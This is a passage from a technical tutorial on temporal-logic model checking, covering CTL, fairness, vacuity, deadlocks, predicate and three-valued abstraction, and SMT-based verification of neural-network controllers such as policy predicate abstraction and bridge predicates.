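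How strong the fairness assumption must be depends on the model. Slides from the University of Pisa describe a protocol that tries to send a message. The message is either delivered, which returns the protocol to its start, or lost, which leads to another attempt. AG AF start fails because every attempt may lose the message. It holds under *strong fairness*, which requires the protocol to deliver infinitely often if it tries infinitely often. *Weak fairness* is not enough, because it requires delivery only if the protocol is trying continuously from some point on, and each failure briefly moves the protocol from the "trying" state to the "lost" state. Weak fairness would be enough for the cart, which stays at the same position while it slips. If each slip sent the cart into a separate reset state, it would need strong fairness.

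A badly chosen fairness assumption can make the verdict worthless. Suppose the engineer tries to exclude endless slipping by requiring the cart to change position infinitely often. A docked cart never changes position again, so no path is fair. Every formula that begins with A and a temporal operator is then true, including AF collision, and EF docked is false. The Pisa slides call a fairness assumption *realizable* if every reachable state has at least one fair path, and a checker can test this before it checks anything else.

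Even a realizable assumption may not hold for the real machine. If the floor under the cart is permanently icy, the proof of AF docked does not apply. Fairness also does not limit how long docking takes, because a fair path may contain a million slips in a row.

### CTL and linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has the same temporal operators as CTL but no path quantifiers. An LTL formula describes one path, and a system satisfies the formula if it holds on every path from the initial states. The LTL formulas G ¬collision, F docked and G(alarm → F rule_in_charge) mean the same as the CTL formulas with A in front of each temporal operator.

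AG EF docked has no equivalent in LTL. A broken cart that stays at 10 forever has only one path, 10, 10, 10, …, which is also a path of the slipping cart. Any LTL formula that is true on all of the slipping cart's paths is therefore true of the broken cart. But AG EF docked is true of the slipping cart and false of the broken one, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. Katoen gives this argument for a general proposition.

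An LTL checker can test EF docked on its own indirectly, by checking G ¬docked from the starting position, because any counterexample is a run that docks. Katoen points out that this fails for nested formulas such as AG EF docked, which require testing whether docking is possible from every reachable state.

In the other direction, the LTL formula FG p, "from some point on, p is always true", has no equivalent in CTL. The obvious candidate is AF AG p, which TU Graz (2024) discusses in a lecture exercise. Katoen uses a three-state example to show that the two formulas differ. Suppose a controller runs steadily, may make a single correction at any time, and then runs steadily forever. Every run eventually stays steady, so FG steady is true. But on the run where the correction never happens, it always remains possible, so the run never reaches a state from which every future stays steady, and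 AF AG steady is false. This example rules out only AF AG p, but Katoen lists FG p among the LTL formulas that no CTL formula can express.

Katoen also gives a test for whether a CTL formula can be written in LTL. Delete all its path quantifiers, and if the resulting LTL formula is not equivalent to the original, no LTL formula is. Deleting them from AG EF docked gives GF docked, which means that the cart is docked infinitely often. This is false for the slipping cart, so the two formulas are not equivalent and AG EF docked cannot be written in LTL.

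Known LTL model-checking algorithms take time proportional to the model's size times 2 to the power of the formula's length. CTL model checking takes time only linear in the formula's length, but Katoen argues that this does not make CTL more efficient, because an LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than its CTL equivalent. His example is a route that visits each of four places exactly once. An LTL formula can require a visit to each place and limit the number of steps, whereas a CTL formula has to list all 4! = 24 possible orders.

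A larger logic, CTL\*, allows quantifiers and temporal operators in any combination and includes both CTL and LTL. It can express fairness directly, with formulas such as A(GF moved → F docked). Clarke, Emerson and Sistla prove that checking CTL\* is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial memory, and they consider this a reason to stay with CTL and build fairness into its quantifiers. For hybrid controllers, the practical advantage of CTL over LTL is that it can express AG EF, the pattern for being able to recover from every reachable state.

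### Formulas that are true for the wrong reason

Suppose someone types the alarm condition as x > 40 instead of x ≤ 4. The cart never gets that far from the wall, so the alarm never goes off, and AG(alarm → AF rule_in_charge) holds *vacuously* for both the original and the slipping cart. It would still hold if someone deleted the rule.

A false verdict usually comes with a counterexample that an engineer can inspect, but most tools return nothing to inspect when the verdict is true. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* therefore recommends treating successful checks with suspicion too, since the model or the specification may contain errors. It builds on a method by Beer and colleagues that detects vacuous formulas and produces an "interesting witness" for the others. For the handover formula, such a witness would be a run in which the alarm goes off and the rule takes charge.

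A common test is to replace one part of the formula with the constant that makes the formula harder to satisfy, then check the formula again. If it is still true, that part did not affect the result. In the handover formula, replacing AF rule_in_charge with "false" gives AG(alarm → false), which means the alarm never goes off. This is true with the mistyped condition, which exposes the error, but false with the correct one, because a cart that starts at 10 sets off the alarm at 4.

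Replacing "alarm" with "true" gives AG AF rule_in_charge. This formula holds for the original cart, even with the correct alarm, because every run ends with the rule in charge whether or not the alarm sounds. The handover formula is therefore vacuous in "alarm", even though nothing is wrong with the cart, and the fact that it holds is not evidence that the alarm works. When a formula is vacuous, an engineer has to look more closely and decide whether there is a mistake.

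### States with no way out

In CTL, every state must have a successor. A hybrid controller can violate this requirement if neither of its parts acts in some states. Suppose the rule acts when x ≤ 3, but the network is mistakenly set to act only when x > 4. Without slips, the cart moves from 10 to 6 and then to 4, where neither part has an action. This state is a *deadlock*, meaning that it has no successor.

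On this model, Jackson's calculation of AF docked gives a wrong answer. A state belongs to pre∀(Y) if all its successors are in Y, so a state without successors belongs to it for every Y. State 4 has no successors, so it joins the set in the first round along with 3. Then 6 joins because its only successor is 4, and 10 follows. By this calculation every run docks, but a cart that starts at 10 stops at 4 and never docks.

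Other formulas can be used to detect the problem. EF docked is true only at state 3, because state 4 has no transition to state 3. In a proper model AF docked implies EF docked, so a state where AF docked is true but EF docked is false must lead to a deadlock. A more direct test is AG EX true, which requires every reachable state to have at least one successor.

Engineers usually repair a deadlock by adding a transition from the stuck state to itself. AF docked then correctly fails at states 10, 6 and 4. The stuck state should also get a label such as "stuck", because AG ¬collision holds even when the cart has stopped for lack of instructions, and the fault can only be detected by checking a requirement such as AG ¬stuck.

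Combining two transition systems can also create deadlocks, even if every state in each system has a successor, as Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg notes. Systems that communicate must take shared steps at the same time. For example, if a network can hand over control only at distances where the rule cannot yet accept it, both wait forever.

Predicate abstraction can hide a deadlock of this kind. The abstract state far contains the distances between 3 and 4, where the cart is stuck, but it also contains 6 and 10, which have successors. Far therefore has successors in the graph, and AG EX true passes. An SMT solver can find the gap before anyone builds the graph, by searching for a distance where no part of the controller can act:

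0 ≤ x ≤ 10, not (x > 4), not (x ≤ 3).

The constraints are satisfiable, for instance with x = 3.5.

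## Which verdicts on the abstraction hold for the real controller

The graph of far, docked and collision over-approximates the docking cart, so it has more runs than the cart does. Whether a verdict on the graph also holds for the cart depends on the formula's path quantifiers and on whether the verdict is "true" or "false".

### Formulas about every run

*Universal CTL*, or ACTL, is the part of CTL that quantifies only over all futures. A formula belongs to ACTL if no E remains after every negation has been pushed inwards until it applies only to atomic propositions. AG ¬collision and AF docked are therefore in ACTL, but ¬AF docked is not, because it is equivalent to EG ¬docked.

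Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, proved that a universal formula that is true in an over-approximation is also true in the real system. Write h(s) for the abstract state that contains the concrete state s. The theorem rests on three conditions:

- If a run can start in s, a path in the graph can start in h(s).
- If the system can step from s to t, the graph has a step from h(s) to h(t).
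- Each atomic proposition has the same truth value in s and in h(s).

For any real run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the sequence h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a path in the graph, by the second condition. If AF docked is true at h(s₀), every path from h(s₀) reaches a docked state, so this path reaches one at some position i. By the third condition, the cart is also docked in sᵢ. This holds for every run from s₀, so AF docked is true at s₀. The proof treats the other operators the same way, position by position, and works through nested formulas from the inside outwards. It doesn't depend on the number of concrete states, so it applies to the cart, which has infinitely many.

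The formula AG ¬collision is true on the three-state graph, so the real cart never hits the wall. Extra transitions in the graph cannot invalidate this proof, because they only add paths on which the formula must also hold.

A pairing of system states with graph states can replace the function h in the theorem. Paired states must have the same labels, and for every step from a system state, its partner must have a step to a state paired with the new system state. If such a pairing covers all the initial states, the graph *simulates* the system. Grumberg states the theorem in this form in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* (2001). Dams, Grumberg and Gerth report in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* that two models satisfy the same universal CTL formulas precisely when each simulates the other.

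Clarke, Grumberg and Long applied the theorem to a program that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by shifting and adding. They replaced one factor and the result with their remainders modulo a number m. Their universal formulas required the program to acknowledge each request eventually and the output to have the right remainder at that point, unless the program signaled an overflow. They checked this for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. No two of these numbers share a factor, and their product is 110,880, which exceeds the 65,536 possible outputs, so the five remainders together determine the output. The checks took just under 30 minutes on a workstation of the time, whereas checking the same formulas without abstraction was impractical. A program that always signaled an overflow would also have passed, so they checked the overflow signal with a second abstraction, which kept only the approximate size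 of each number.

### False loops

AF docked is false on the three-state graph because of the endless path far, far, far, … This is a false alarm for the original cart but a real failure for the slipping cart, which has the same graph. So when a universal formula is false on an over-approximation, that verdict alone doesn't show whether the formula holds for the real system.

Such loops appear whenever a system can move from one state to another in the same group. Grumberg's other tutorial, *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, describes a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If green and yellow form one group, "go", the step from green to yellow becomes a step from go to itself. The abstract graph therefore has a path that stays in go forever, although the real light always turns red again.

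To test whether the cart's loop is real, we can use an SMT solver to search for a run that is far at four consecutive moments. Such a run would have to start above 10, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the loop is false. For finite systems, Grumberg limits how many times such a test must go round a loop. If the smallest group on the loop has k concrete states, a run that goes round k + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and it can then repeat the part between those visits forever.

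No such limit exists for real-valued distances, because a run can follow a loop forever without repeating a state. If no rule stopped the cart at 3, it would visit 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. These distances stay above 2 without repeating, so if the requirement were to reach x ≤ 2, the loop in the group x > 2 would be genuine.

False alarms also occur without loops. *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation* (Baldan, Bruni and colleagues, 2025) translates each universal formula into a program that returns the states where the formula fails. The analysis over-approximates the returned set, so an empty result proves the formula. In the paper's model of cars at a traffic light, this proves that no car ever drives on red. It is also true in the model that whenever the light is green, the car is driving in the next state, but the analysis raises an alarm for this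 formula because the smallest available group that contains the green states also contains others.

### Splitting far into bands

Adding the predicates x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 6 divides far into three bands. For the cart without slips, they behave as follows:

| Band | Distance now | Distance after one move | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| outer | 6 < x ≤ 10 | 4 < x′ ≤ 6 | middle |
| middle | 4 < x ≤ 6 | 3 < x′ ≤ 4 | inner |
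| inner | 3 < x ≤ 4 | 2.5 < x′ ≤ 3 | docked |

Each band now has a single successor, closer to the wall, so the false loop is gone. Computing AF docked starts with docked and adds inner, middle and outer in turn. AF docked is therefore true on the split graph and, by the preservation theorem, for the cart.

The proof uses the upper limit of 10. A cart that starts at 10 or less never moves away from the wall, so we can give the solver x ≤ 10 as an extra constraint. Without it, the outer band would also contain 20, and a cart at 20 moves to 11. The outer band would then have a step back to itself, so AF docked would fail again.

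We get the thresholds 4 and 6 by working backwards from the goal, since they don't appear in the rule or in the definitions of "docked" and "collision". The next distance is at most 3 if 0.5x + 1 ≤ 3, which means x ≤ 4. It is at most 4 if x ≤ 6, and at most 6 if x ≤ 10. The goal is therefore one move away from the inner band, two from the middle and three from the outer.

The safety proof needed no such count, because to prove AG ¬collision it was enough that no step from far or docked leads to collision, however long the cart stays in far. For a liveness property, the predicates have to measure progress towards the goal. Recording only that the cart gets closer with each move would not be enough, since the cart without its stopping rule also gets closer to 2 with each move but never arrives.

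Proving progress also requires a graph of a certain minimum size. If a real run passes through more undocked states than the graph has undocked groups, it visits some group twice before docking. The graph then contains a loop that avoids docked, so AF docked is false on it. The run 10, 6, 4, 3 has three undocked states, so the proof needs at least three undocked groups. A network that moved the cart by 0.1 at a time would take 70 moves to get from 10 to 3, and the proof would need at least 70 undocked groups.

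If the cart could start at any distance, no finite set of predicates would be enough. Every run would still dock, but for any graph, some starting distance would need more moves than the graph has groups. A proof would need an argument about x as well as the graph.

The multiplier program of Clarke, Grumberg and Long shifts its first factor right by one bit each round and stops when the factor reaches 0, so this factor measures the program's progress. They kept its exact value because its bits control the additions, but the proof that the program terminates also depends on it.

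### Formulas about some run

The preservation theorem gives an abstract path for every real run. A formula with E would need the reverse, a real run for a given abstract path, which may not exist. For example, suppose a faulty cart's motor works only at distances of 4 or less. The cart can move from 4 to 3 and otherwise stays where it is, so it has the same three-state graph as the original cart. EF docked is true on this graph because of the step from far to docked, but a faulty cart that starts at 10 never moves and so never docks.

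Conversely, a "false" verdict on a formula such as EF docked is conclusive. If a real run docked, the matching abstract path would dock too. For formulas with only one kind of quantifier, an over-approximation thus gives these guarantees:

| Formula | True on the graph | False on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| only A | true of the system | no conclusion |
| only E | no conclusion | false of the system |

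One way round the problem is to prove a stronger formula. AF docked implies EF docked, since every state has at least one future, and AG AF docked implies AG EF docked. The split graph therefore proves all four formulas for the original cart. Clarke and colleagues give similar advice about deadlock, which is to show that a system can always continue by proving that it will make progress. This method works only if the stronger formula is true, and AF docked is not true of the slipping cart.

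### May and must steps

To prove formulas with E, the graph needs steps that the real system can always follow. The abstract steps so far are *may transitions*, which go from A to B if at least one concrete state in [A] has a successor in [B]. A step from A to B is a *must transition* if every concrete state in [A] has a successor in [B].

Every path of must transitions matches a real run. Any concrete state in the first group has a successor in the second group, and because the next must transition applies to every state in that group, this successor has a successor in the third, and so on. Must transitions therefore give an under-approximation, which contains only behavior that the system has. If a formula whose only path quantifier is E is true on this under-approximation, it is also true of the system.

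The idea of two kinds of step comes from *A modal process logic* (Larsen and Thomsen, 1988), which used it for specifications, where a designer must implement some steps and may implement or omit others. Grumberg describes an abstract model with both kinds, in which A refers to the paths of one kind and E to the paths of the other. Any CTL formula that is true of this model is also true of the real system.

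A solver can test for must transitions by looking for an exception. To show that the original cart always moves from outer to middle, we ask for a solution of

6 < x ≤ 10, x′ = 0.5x + 1, not (4 < x′ ≤ 6).

No exception exists, so this is a must transition. The slipping cart's next distance is either x or 0.5x + 1, so an exception would need both values to lie outside the middle band, and again none exists. The test becomes harder if a move can end anywhere in a continuous range, because the solver must then handle a statement of the form "for every x there is an x′".

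Must transitions also show a difference between the carts that the may transitions do not. On the three-state graph, the slipping cart has a must transition from far to far because it can slip at any distance, but the original cart does not, because from 4 it can only dock. Neither cart has a must transition from far to docked, since neither can dock in one move from 10.

### True, false and unknown

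In *three-valued* CTL, a formula on the abstract graph can be true, false or unknown. Both definite verdicts hold for the real system. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives the rule for AX:

- AX p is true if p is true after every may transition.
- AX p is false if p is false after at least one must transition.
- Otherwise AX p is unknown.

EX p is true if p is true after at least one must transition, false if p is false after every may transition, and unknown otherwise. An atomic proposition is unknown in a group where it is true of some concrete states and false of others.

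Shoham and Grumberg (2004), in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, extend these rules to the longer operators by running the fixed-point calculation twice, once for the states where the formula is true and once for those where it is false. For the slipping cart on the three-state graph, the "true" calculation for EF docked starts with docked and adds any state with a must transition into the set. Far's only must transition is to itself, so the calculation stops. The "false" calculation starts with far and collision, and removes any state with a may transition out of the set. It removes far, which has a may transition to docked, and keeps collision. Far is in neither result, so EF docked is unknown there.

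The verdicts for a cart that starts between 3 and 10 are:

| Formula | Original cart, three states | Original cart, split | Slipping cart, three states | Slipping cart, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG ¬collision | true | true | true | true |
| AF docked | unknown | true | false | false |
| EF docked | unknown | true | unknown | true |
| AG EF docked | unknown | true | unknown | true |

The verdict "false" on AF docked now holds for the real slipping cart, because the transition from far to far is a must transition, which the cart can follow forever by slipping. For the original cart, that transition is only a may transition, so the verdict changes from a misleading "false" to "unknown".

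Fairness alone would not make AF docked hold on the three-state graph. Even if we exclude endless slipping, the loop from far to far remains, because successful moves such as the one from 10 to 6 also produce it. On the split graph only slips cause loops, so AF docked holds under the fairness assumption of the previous section.

"Unknown" means that the rules give no proof either way, even if the answer is obvious. If the states with 1 ≤ x ≤ 3 and those with x < 1 form a single group, "collision" is unknown in that group, and so is "collision or not collision", although it is true of every state. When the initial verdict is unknown, Shoham and Grumberg can always trace it to an undecided atomic proposition or to a may transition that is not a must transition. For EF docked on the three-state graph, the cause is the transition from far to docked.

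### Why AG EF needs both kinds of step

*Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions*, a set of lecture slides, describes AG EF reset as a combination of universal safety and existential liveness. The proof follows may transitions for the AG part, which has to cover every state the system might reach, and must transitions for the EF part, which needs a route that really exists.

If we used may transitions for both parts, the faulty cart would pass, though it cannot leave 10. Using must transitions for both can also give a wrong verdict. Suppose the slipping cart's wheel can also jam permanently at exactly 6. On the split graph, the transition from middle to a new group, jammed, is a may transition but not a must transition, because a cart at 5 cannot jam. A search along must transitions alone would miss the jammed group and wrongly report that AG EF docked is true. With both kinds, the verdict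 is unknown, because the search along may transitions finds the jammed group, where EF docked is false, but the graph does not prove that the cart can get there.

Without the jam, AG EF docked is true on the split graph. A cart in any band may slip, but it can also make its next move successfully, so each step down to the next band is a must transition. A path of must transitions leads from every reachable group to docked. This result needs no fairness assumption, and checking AF docked could not establish it.

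For both the original and the slipping cart, every may transition on the split graph is also a must transition, so the graph and the cart can each match the other's steps. This relation is called *bisimulation*. As Grumberg states, bisimilar systems satisfy exactly the same CTL formulas, so no formula about "docked" and "collision" can be unknown on this graph. Larger systems rarely allow such a match. Clarke and colleagues, who define exactness more strictly, found that requiring it generally allows very little simplification.

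### When a finer graph proves less

Splitting a group can only help with universal formulas, because it removes false paths and adds none. But it can also remove must transitions, so an existential formula that was true can become unknown. Suppose we add the predicate x ≤ 5 to the split graph of the slipping cart, which divides the middle band into 4 < x ≤ 5 and 5 < x ≤ 6. From 7 the cart can move to 4.5, in the lower half, and from 10 it can move to 6, in the upper half. Neither half is within one move of every distance in the outer band, so the must transition from outer to middle has no replacement. EF docked was true in the outer band and is now unknown, although the new graph distinguishes more states.

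We could repair this by also adding the predicate x ≤ 8. The distances from 6 to 8 then lead to the lower half and those from 8 to 10 to the upper half. But in a larger system, each such repair may break the must transitions into the groups it splits. According to Shoham and Grumberg, an earlier remedy kept the unsplit groups in the graph alongside the new ones. This preserves the old proofs, but a proof can't combine the old must transitions with the information gained from the split.

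Their own solution is a *hyper-transition*, which leads from one group to a set of groups. It requires every concrete state in the first group to have a successor in at least one group in the set. The outer band has a hyper-transition to the two halves of the middle band. Both halves have must transitions to inner, and inner has one to docked, so EF docked is true in the outer band again.

We still need a measure of progress when we use hyper-transitions. On the three-state graph, every far state of the original cart has a successor in far or docked, which gives a hyper-transition from far to the set {far, docked}. To conclude from this hyper-transition that EF docked is true in far, we would already have to know that EF docked is true in far.

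The number of hyper-transitions can grow exponentially with the number of abstract states, though Shoham and Grumberg's 2004 construction avoids this in many cases. Their *3-Valued Abstraction* (2006) shows that even models with hyper-transitions are less precise than a given choice of abstract states allows, and proposes a new class of models that comes closer.

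## Computing abstract transitions through a neural network

So far, every test for an abstract step has used the formula x′ = 0.5x + 1 in place of the docking cart's network. A network with a hundred ReLU units rarely reduces to one formula over a whole group of states, so the solver's constraints have to describe the network itself. Vinzent and colleagues introduced *policy predicate abstraction* for this purpose in 2022. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, and in their work a trained network computes it. Their graph contains a step only if the network picks that step's action in at least one concrete state where the action makes the step.

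### Why the output range is not enough

A simpler approach would leave the network out and give the solver only the range of its outputs. While the cart is in far, between 3 and 10, the network's output u is above 0.5 and up to 4. The test for a step from far to collision is then

3 < x ≤ 10, 0.5 < u ≤ 4, x′ = x − u, x′ < 1.

These constraints have a solution, since x = 3.5 and u = 4 give x′ = −0.5. The graph therefore gets a step from far to collision, which makes AG ¬collision false on the graph. But this collision cannot happen, because at x = 3.5 the network outputs 0.75, which takes the cart to 2.75. If we replace the range with u = ReLU(0.5x − 1), the constraints have no solution, and the exact test correctly leaves the step out.

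A tighter range would not help, because the network produces every output above 0.5 and up to 4 somewhere in far. The range, like interval arithmetic in the first section, loses the connection between x and u.

Smaller groups restore part of this connection. For the three bands that proved AF docked in the previous section, the ranges give:

| Band | Output range | Next distance from the ranges | True next distance |
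|---|---|---|---|
| outer, 6 < x ≤ 10 | 2 < u ≤ 4 | 2 < x′ < 8 | 4 < x′ ≤ 6 |
| middle, 4 < x ≤ 6 | 1 < u ≤ 2 | 2 < x′ < 5 | 3 < x′ ≤ 4 |
| inner, 3 < x ≤ 4 | 0.5 < u ≤ 1 | 2 < x′ < 3.5 | 2.5 < x′ ≤ 3 |

No band leads to collision now, so the ranges prove AG ¬collision. But with the ranges, each band also appears to lead back to itself. For example, they allow a move from 4 to 3.4, which is still in the inner band. These false loops prevent a proof of AF docked, although the exact test allows one with the same bands. Splitting the inner band at 3.5 would remove its loop, and the other two bands need similar splits.

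### Testing which action the network picks

The cart's network outputs the length of a move. The networks of Vinzent and colleagues instead output a score for each action in a finite list, and the controller takes the action with the highest score.

Consider a second cart, whose distance is always a whole number from 0 to 10. When x is above 3, its network chooses between "drive", which lowers x by 2, and "sprint", which lowers x by 4. The scores are

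drive: ReLU(2x − 9) + ReLU(9 − 2x)
sprint: 0.5.

Drive scores 1 at distances 4 and 5, and more at larger distances, so this cart never sprints. It also never collides, because a drive from 4 ends at 2. A sprint from 4 would end at 0, inside the wall, so a graph that ignores the network has a step from far to collision.

Plain predicate abstraction includes a step from A to B with action a if a takes some concrete state in [A] to a state in [B]. Policy predicate abstraction also requires the network to pick a in that concrete state. For example, a sprint at distance 4 would cause a collision, but the network doesn't pick it there, so that state doesn't justify a sprint step to a collision.

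The technical report by Vinzent and colleagues gives the full encoding for an SMT solver. Each hidden unit gets two real-valued variables, z for the weighted sum of its inputs and y for its output. For the second cart, the constraints are

z₁ = 2x − 9, y₁ = z₁ if z₁ ≥ 0, otherwise 0
z₂ = 9 − 2x, y₂ = z₂ if z₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0.

The output layer only adds and scales, so the score of drive is d = y₁ + y₂ and the score of sprint is p = 0.5. The constraint p > d means that the network picks sprint. With more actions, there is one such inequality for each other action. To test whether a sprint can lead from far to collision, we add 3 < x ≤ 10, x′ = x − 4 and x′ < 1. The only whole number x that satisfies these three constraints is 4, where d = 1, so p > d fails and there is no such transition.

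When two actions tie for the highest score, neither passes a test that uses strict inequalities, but the controller still takes one of them. The graph could then lack a real step. Using ≥ instead of > avoids this, although it may add steps that the controller never takes.

The method works for any policy, as long as a solver can test which action the policy picks. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applies the method to policies that consist of many decision trees.

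Vinzent and colleagues use the graph only to prove safety. Like any over-approximation, it can also prove other universal CTL formulas if there are no deadlocks. Their networks can cause deadlocks by picking an unavailable action, which stops the run. They note that an extended version of the method could detect these deadlocks, but its constraints would be substantially more complex.

### Cheaper tests first

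Each ReLU unit adds an either-or choice to the constraints, and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 128 of them. Vinzent and colleagues found the exact test impractically slow when they gave it directly to Z3, a general SMT solver, so they run faster tests first. Every solution of the exact test also satisfies these tests, so if one of them has no solution, neither does the exact test.

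Some of the cheaper tests check only part of what the exact test checks:

| Test | What it checks | What a "no" rules out |
|---|---|---|
| plain transition | whether a can lead from [A] to [B], ignoring the network | the step from A to B with a |
| selection | whether the network picks a anywhere in [A] | every step from A with a |
| applicability | whether a is available anywhere in [A] | every step from A with a |
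| policy-restricted applicability | whether a is both available and picked in some state in [A] | every step from A with a |

On the second cart, the selection test rules out sprinting from far, so there is no need to test each possible destination. But a selection test includes the whole network and can be slow. In the experiments, the extra tests that involve the network sometimes saved time when there were many predicates, but usually took more time than they saved when there were few. The tests without the network never slowed the computation.

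Another test that takes less computation treats integer variables as real numbers. It can therefore use Marabou, an SMT solver for neural networks that extends the Reluplex algorithm. Marabou takes a ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs and determines whether any real values satisfy all of them. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classifies it as sound and complete for questions about a single decision. An abstract step fits this format because the chosen action determines the update. For a sprint, x′ < 1 is equivalent to x < 5, a constraint on the network's input.

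If the real-valued test has no solution, the step does not exist, but a solution may not be a state of the system. On the second cart, for example, x = 4.5 passes the test for a sprint from far to collision, although the distance is never 4.5. Both ReLU units output 0 there, so sprint has the higher output, 0.5 to 0, and the cart would end at 0.5.

*Branch and bound* can settle such cases without the exact test. It picks a variable with a fractional value in the solution and splits the problem on either side of that value. Here one branch adds the constraint x ≤ 4 and the other adds x ≥ 5. In both, drive scores at least 1, so neither branch has a solution and the step does not exist. In general, the search splits again whenever it finds another fractional solution, and stops when it finds a whole-number solution or has ruled out every branch.

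The alternative is to run the exact test but give Z3 a simpler version of the network. Marabou computes bounds on each unit's input. If the bounds imply that a unit is always active or always inactive within the group, Z3 no longer has to consider both cases for that unit. The original cart's network has only one unit, which is active throughout the group "far", so earlier sections could replace the network with a formula.

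The algorithm must also choose which pairs of abstract states to test. With the set of predicates P, an abstract state could have up to 2^|P| successors. To avoid trying every combination, the algorithm assigns truth values to the successor's predicates one at a time and uses each value to infer others. For example, if x ≥ 5 is true, x ≥ 3 must also be true. Once every predicate has a value, the algorithm runs the plain transition test, then the real-valued test with the network, and the exact test only if both have solutions.

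### The experiments of 2022

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on four planning problems, using networks that they had trained by trial and error with rewards:

| Problem | Unsafe state | Starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | the car has hit a wall | 1,000 |
| Blocksworld, 6 or 8 blocks | too many blocks are on the table | 202 or 4,139 |
| SlidingTiles, an 8-tile puzzle | a tile is in a forbidden position | 4,900 |
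| Transport | the truck crosses a bridge with too many packages | over 11.7 million |

Moves in Blocksworld and SlidingTiles can fail, and each failure raises the cost of moving that block or tile. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and each run had limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The predicates compared single variables with thresholds. The researchers added predicates in stages until the largest set distinguished every value of every variable.

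The method finished in only a few cases when it used Z3 alone. Running Marabou first helped, and fixing the units whose behavior Marabou had determined sometimes helped much more. The fastest exact version used branch and bound and never gave the network to Z3. It was only slightly slower than a version that accepted every real-valued solution and so might include false steps.

In Blocksworld, the method proved every abstract starting state safe once the predicates distinguished everything except the costs of moves. This simplified the problem because the proof covered all possible costs without tracking them. In SlidingTiles, the method proved 4,839 of the 4,900 abstract starting states safe, many of them with fewer predicates. The other 61 may include false alarms, but some may be unsafe, since another method found a real two-step violation for one of the SlidingTiles networks.

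In Racetrack, the method proved no starting state safe until it had the full set of predicates. With that full set, each abstract state contains a single concrete state, so grouping states contributed nothing to the proof. Running the network from every starting state and listing all the states it reached took less than a second for each Racetrack network, but ran out of memory on the other three problems.

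The researchers also compared their method with a bounded search, which looks for a violation within a given number of steps and needs a copy of the network for each step. It worked well when there was a short violation. In Racetrack it found a three-step crash in 37 seconds for the smallest network and 317 seconds for the largest. In Transport it found a one-step violation in 57 seconds with 16 units per layer, but needed almost six hours with 32 and found nothing with 64. In Blocksworld it found no violation and could rule out violations only up to a length of four to six steps, depending on the network and the number of blocks, whereas the abstraction's proof covers runs of any length. The comparison is limited because the researchers wrote both competing programs themselves and only the abstraction benefited from hand-chosen predicates.

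### When fixing the network makes checking cheaper

A graph that ignores the network includes the effects of every available action. Each step is easier to compute because the tests don't involve the network, but the graph may have many more reachable states. Which approach is faster depends on the number of predicates.

With few predicates, each group contains many states, and a ReLU unit may be active in some and inactive in others, so Marabou has many cases to consider. In Racetrack, including the network made the computation slower for small and medium sets of predicates. It made the computation faster for larger sets, because the graph without the network kept growing while the network restricted which states were reachable. In Blocksworld, the graph was already smaller with the network than without it at about half the predicates. In Transport, including the network made the computation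 extremely slow with few predicates, but the difference narrowed as more were added.

These savings also depend on the starting states. Vinzent and colleagues build only the part of the graph reachable from them, and a network that always chooses sensible actions may reach a small fraction of all states. They point out that the savings depend on their networks being small. A larger network makes every test harder but doesn't necessarily reach fewer states.

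### Bridge predicates

Sometimes a proof doesn't need the whole graph. An *inductive invariant* is a condition that holds in every starting state, rules out every unsafe state, and remains true after every step. For the original cart, 1 ≤ x ≤ 10 is such a condition. Together these properties prove safety for runs of any length, and the last is the hardest to check. If I is the condition, N describes the network and E describes the environment, the check is

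(I ∧ N ∧ E) → I′,

where I′ is the same condition after the step. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divide this check with a *bridge predicate* B:

(I ∧ N) → B
(B ∧ E) → I′.

The first part concerns only the network, so a tool for neural networks can check it. The second does not involve the network, so an ordinary SMT solver can check it. If both parts hold, so does the original statement.

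A bridge that describes only the network's outputs can fail for the same reason as the output range. Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter that counts from 0 to 3 and then returns to 0. The network outputs −1 to continue and 1 to reset. The strongest bridge on the outputs alone restricts them to −1 or 1. This allows −1 when the counter is at 3, which would take it to 4, although the real network resets it there.

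The bridge therefore has to relate outputs to inputs. For the cart at distances above 3, we can use 0 ≤ u ≤ x − 2. The network satisfies this because its output is 0.5x − 1, which is between 0 and x − 2 whenever x is at least 2. The next distance, x − u, is then between 2 and x, so 1 ≤ x ≤ 10 remains true. If engineers retrain the network, they need to recheck only that its output satisfies 0 ≤ u ≤ x − 2.

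Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm builds bridges automatically from boxes of states, each with bounds on the network's outputs. It starts with the whole candidate condition as one box. If the solver can't show that every step from a box satisfies the condition, the algorithm splits the box and tries again. On the cart, it could split at 4.75 and 6.5, which gives the three ranges that resolved the interval calculation in the first section. Within each range, the bounds on u are tight enough to rule out a collision. The algorithm can also refute a candidate by finding a box from which every step violates the condition. On infinite state spaces it may keep splitting forever, though it finished in all their experiments.

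These experiments used a small maze in which a network controls the position of an object on a plane. Z3 could check the undivided statement for networks with two layers of up to 56 units, but it didn't finish within an hour for larger ones. The check at 56 units took about 20 minutes in the maze without noise. With bridges, every check took less than six seconds, including those for networks with two layers of 1,024 units. In one case, with layers of 128 units, the algorithm showed that the candidate was not inductive. This doesn't show that the network is unsafe, because a different condition might prove it safe.

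These networks had 2,048 hidden units, sixteen times as many as the largest in the 2022 experiments, but the tasks differ. The maze has only two state variables, and Zhou and Tripakis supplied the candidate condition, whereas policy predicate abstraction computes which abstract states are reachable. Their algorithm also halves a box along every dimension, so each split produces four boxes in the maze but would produce 1,024 with ten variables.

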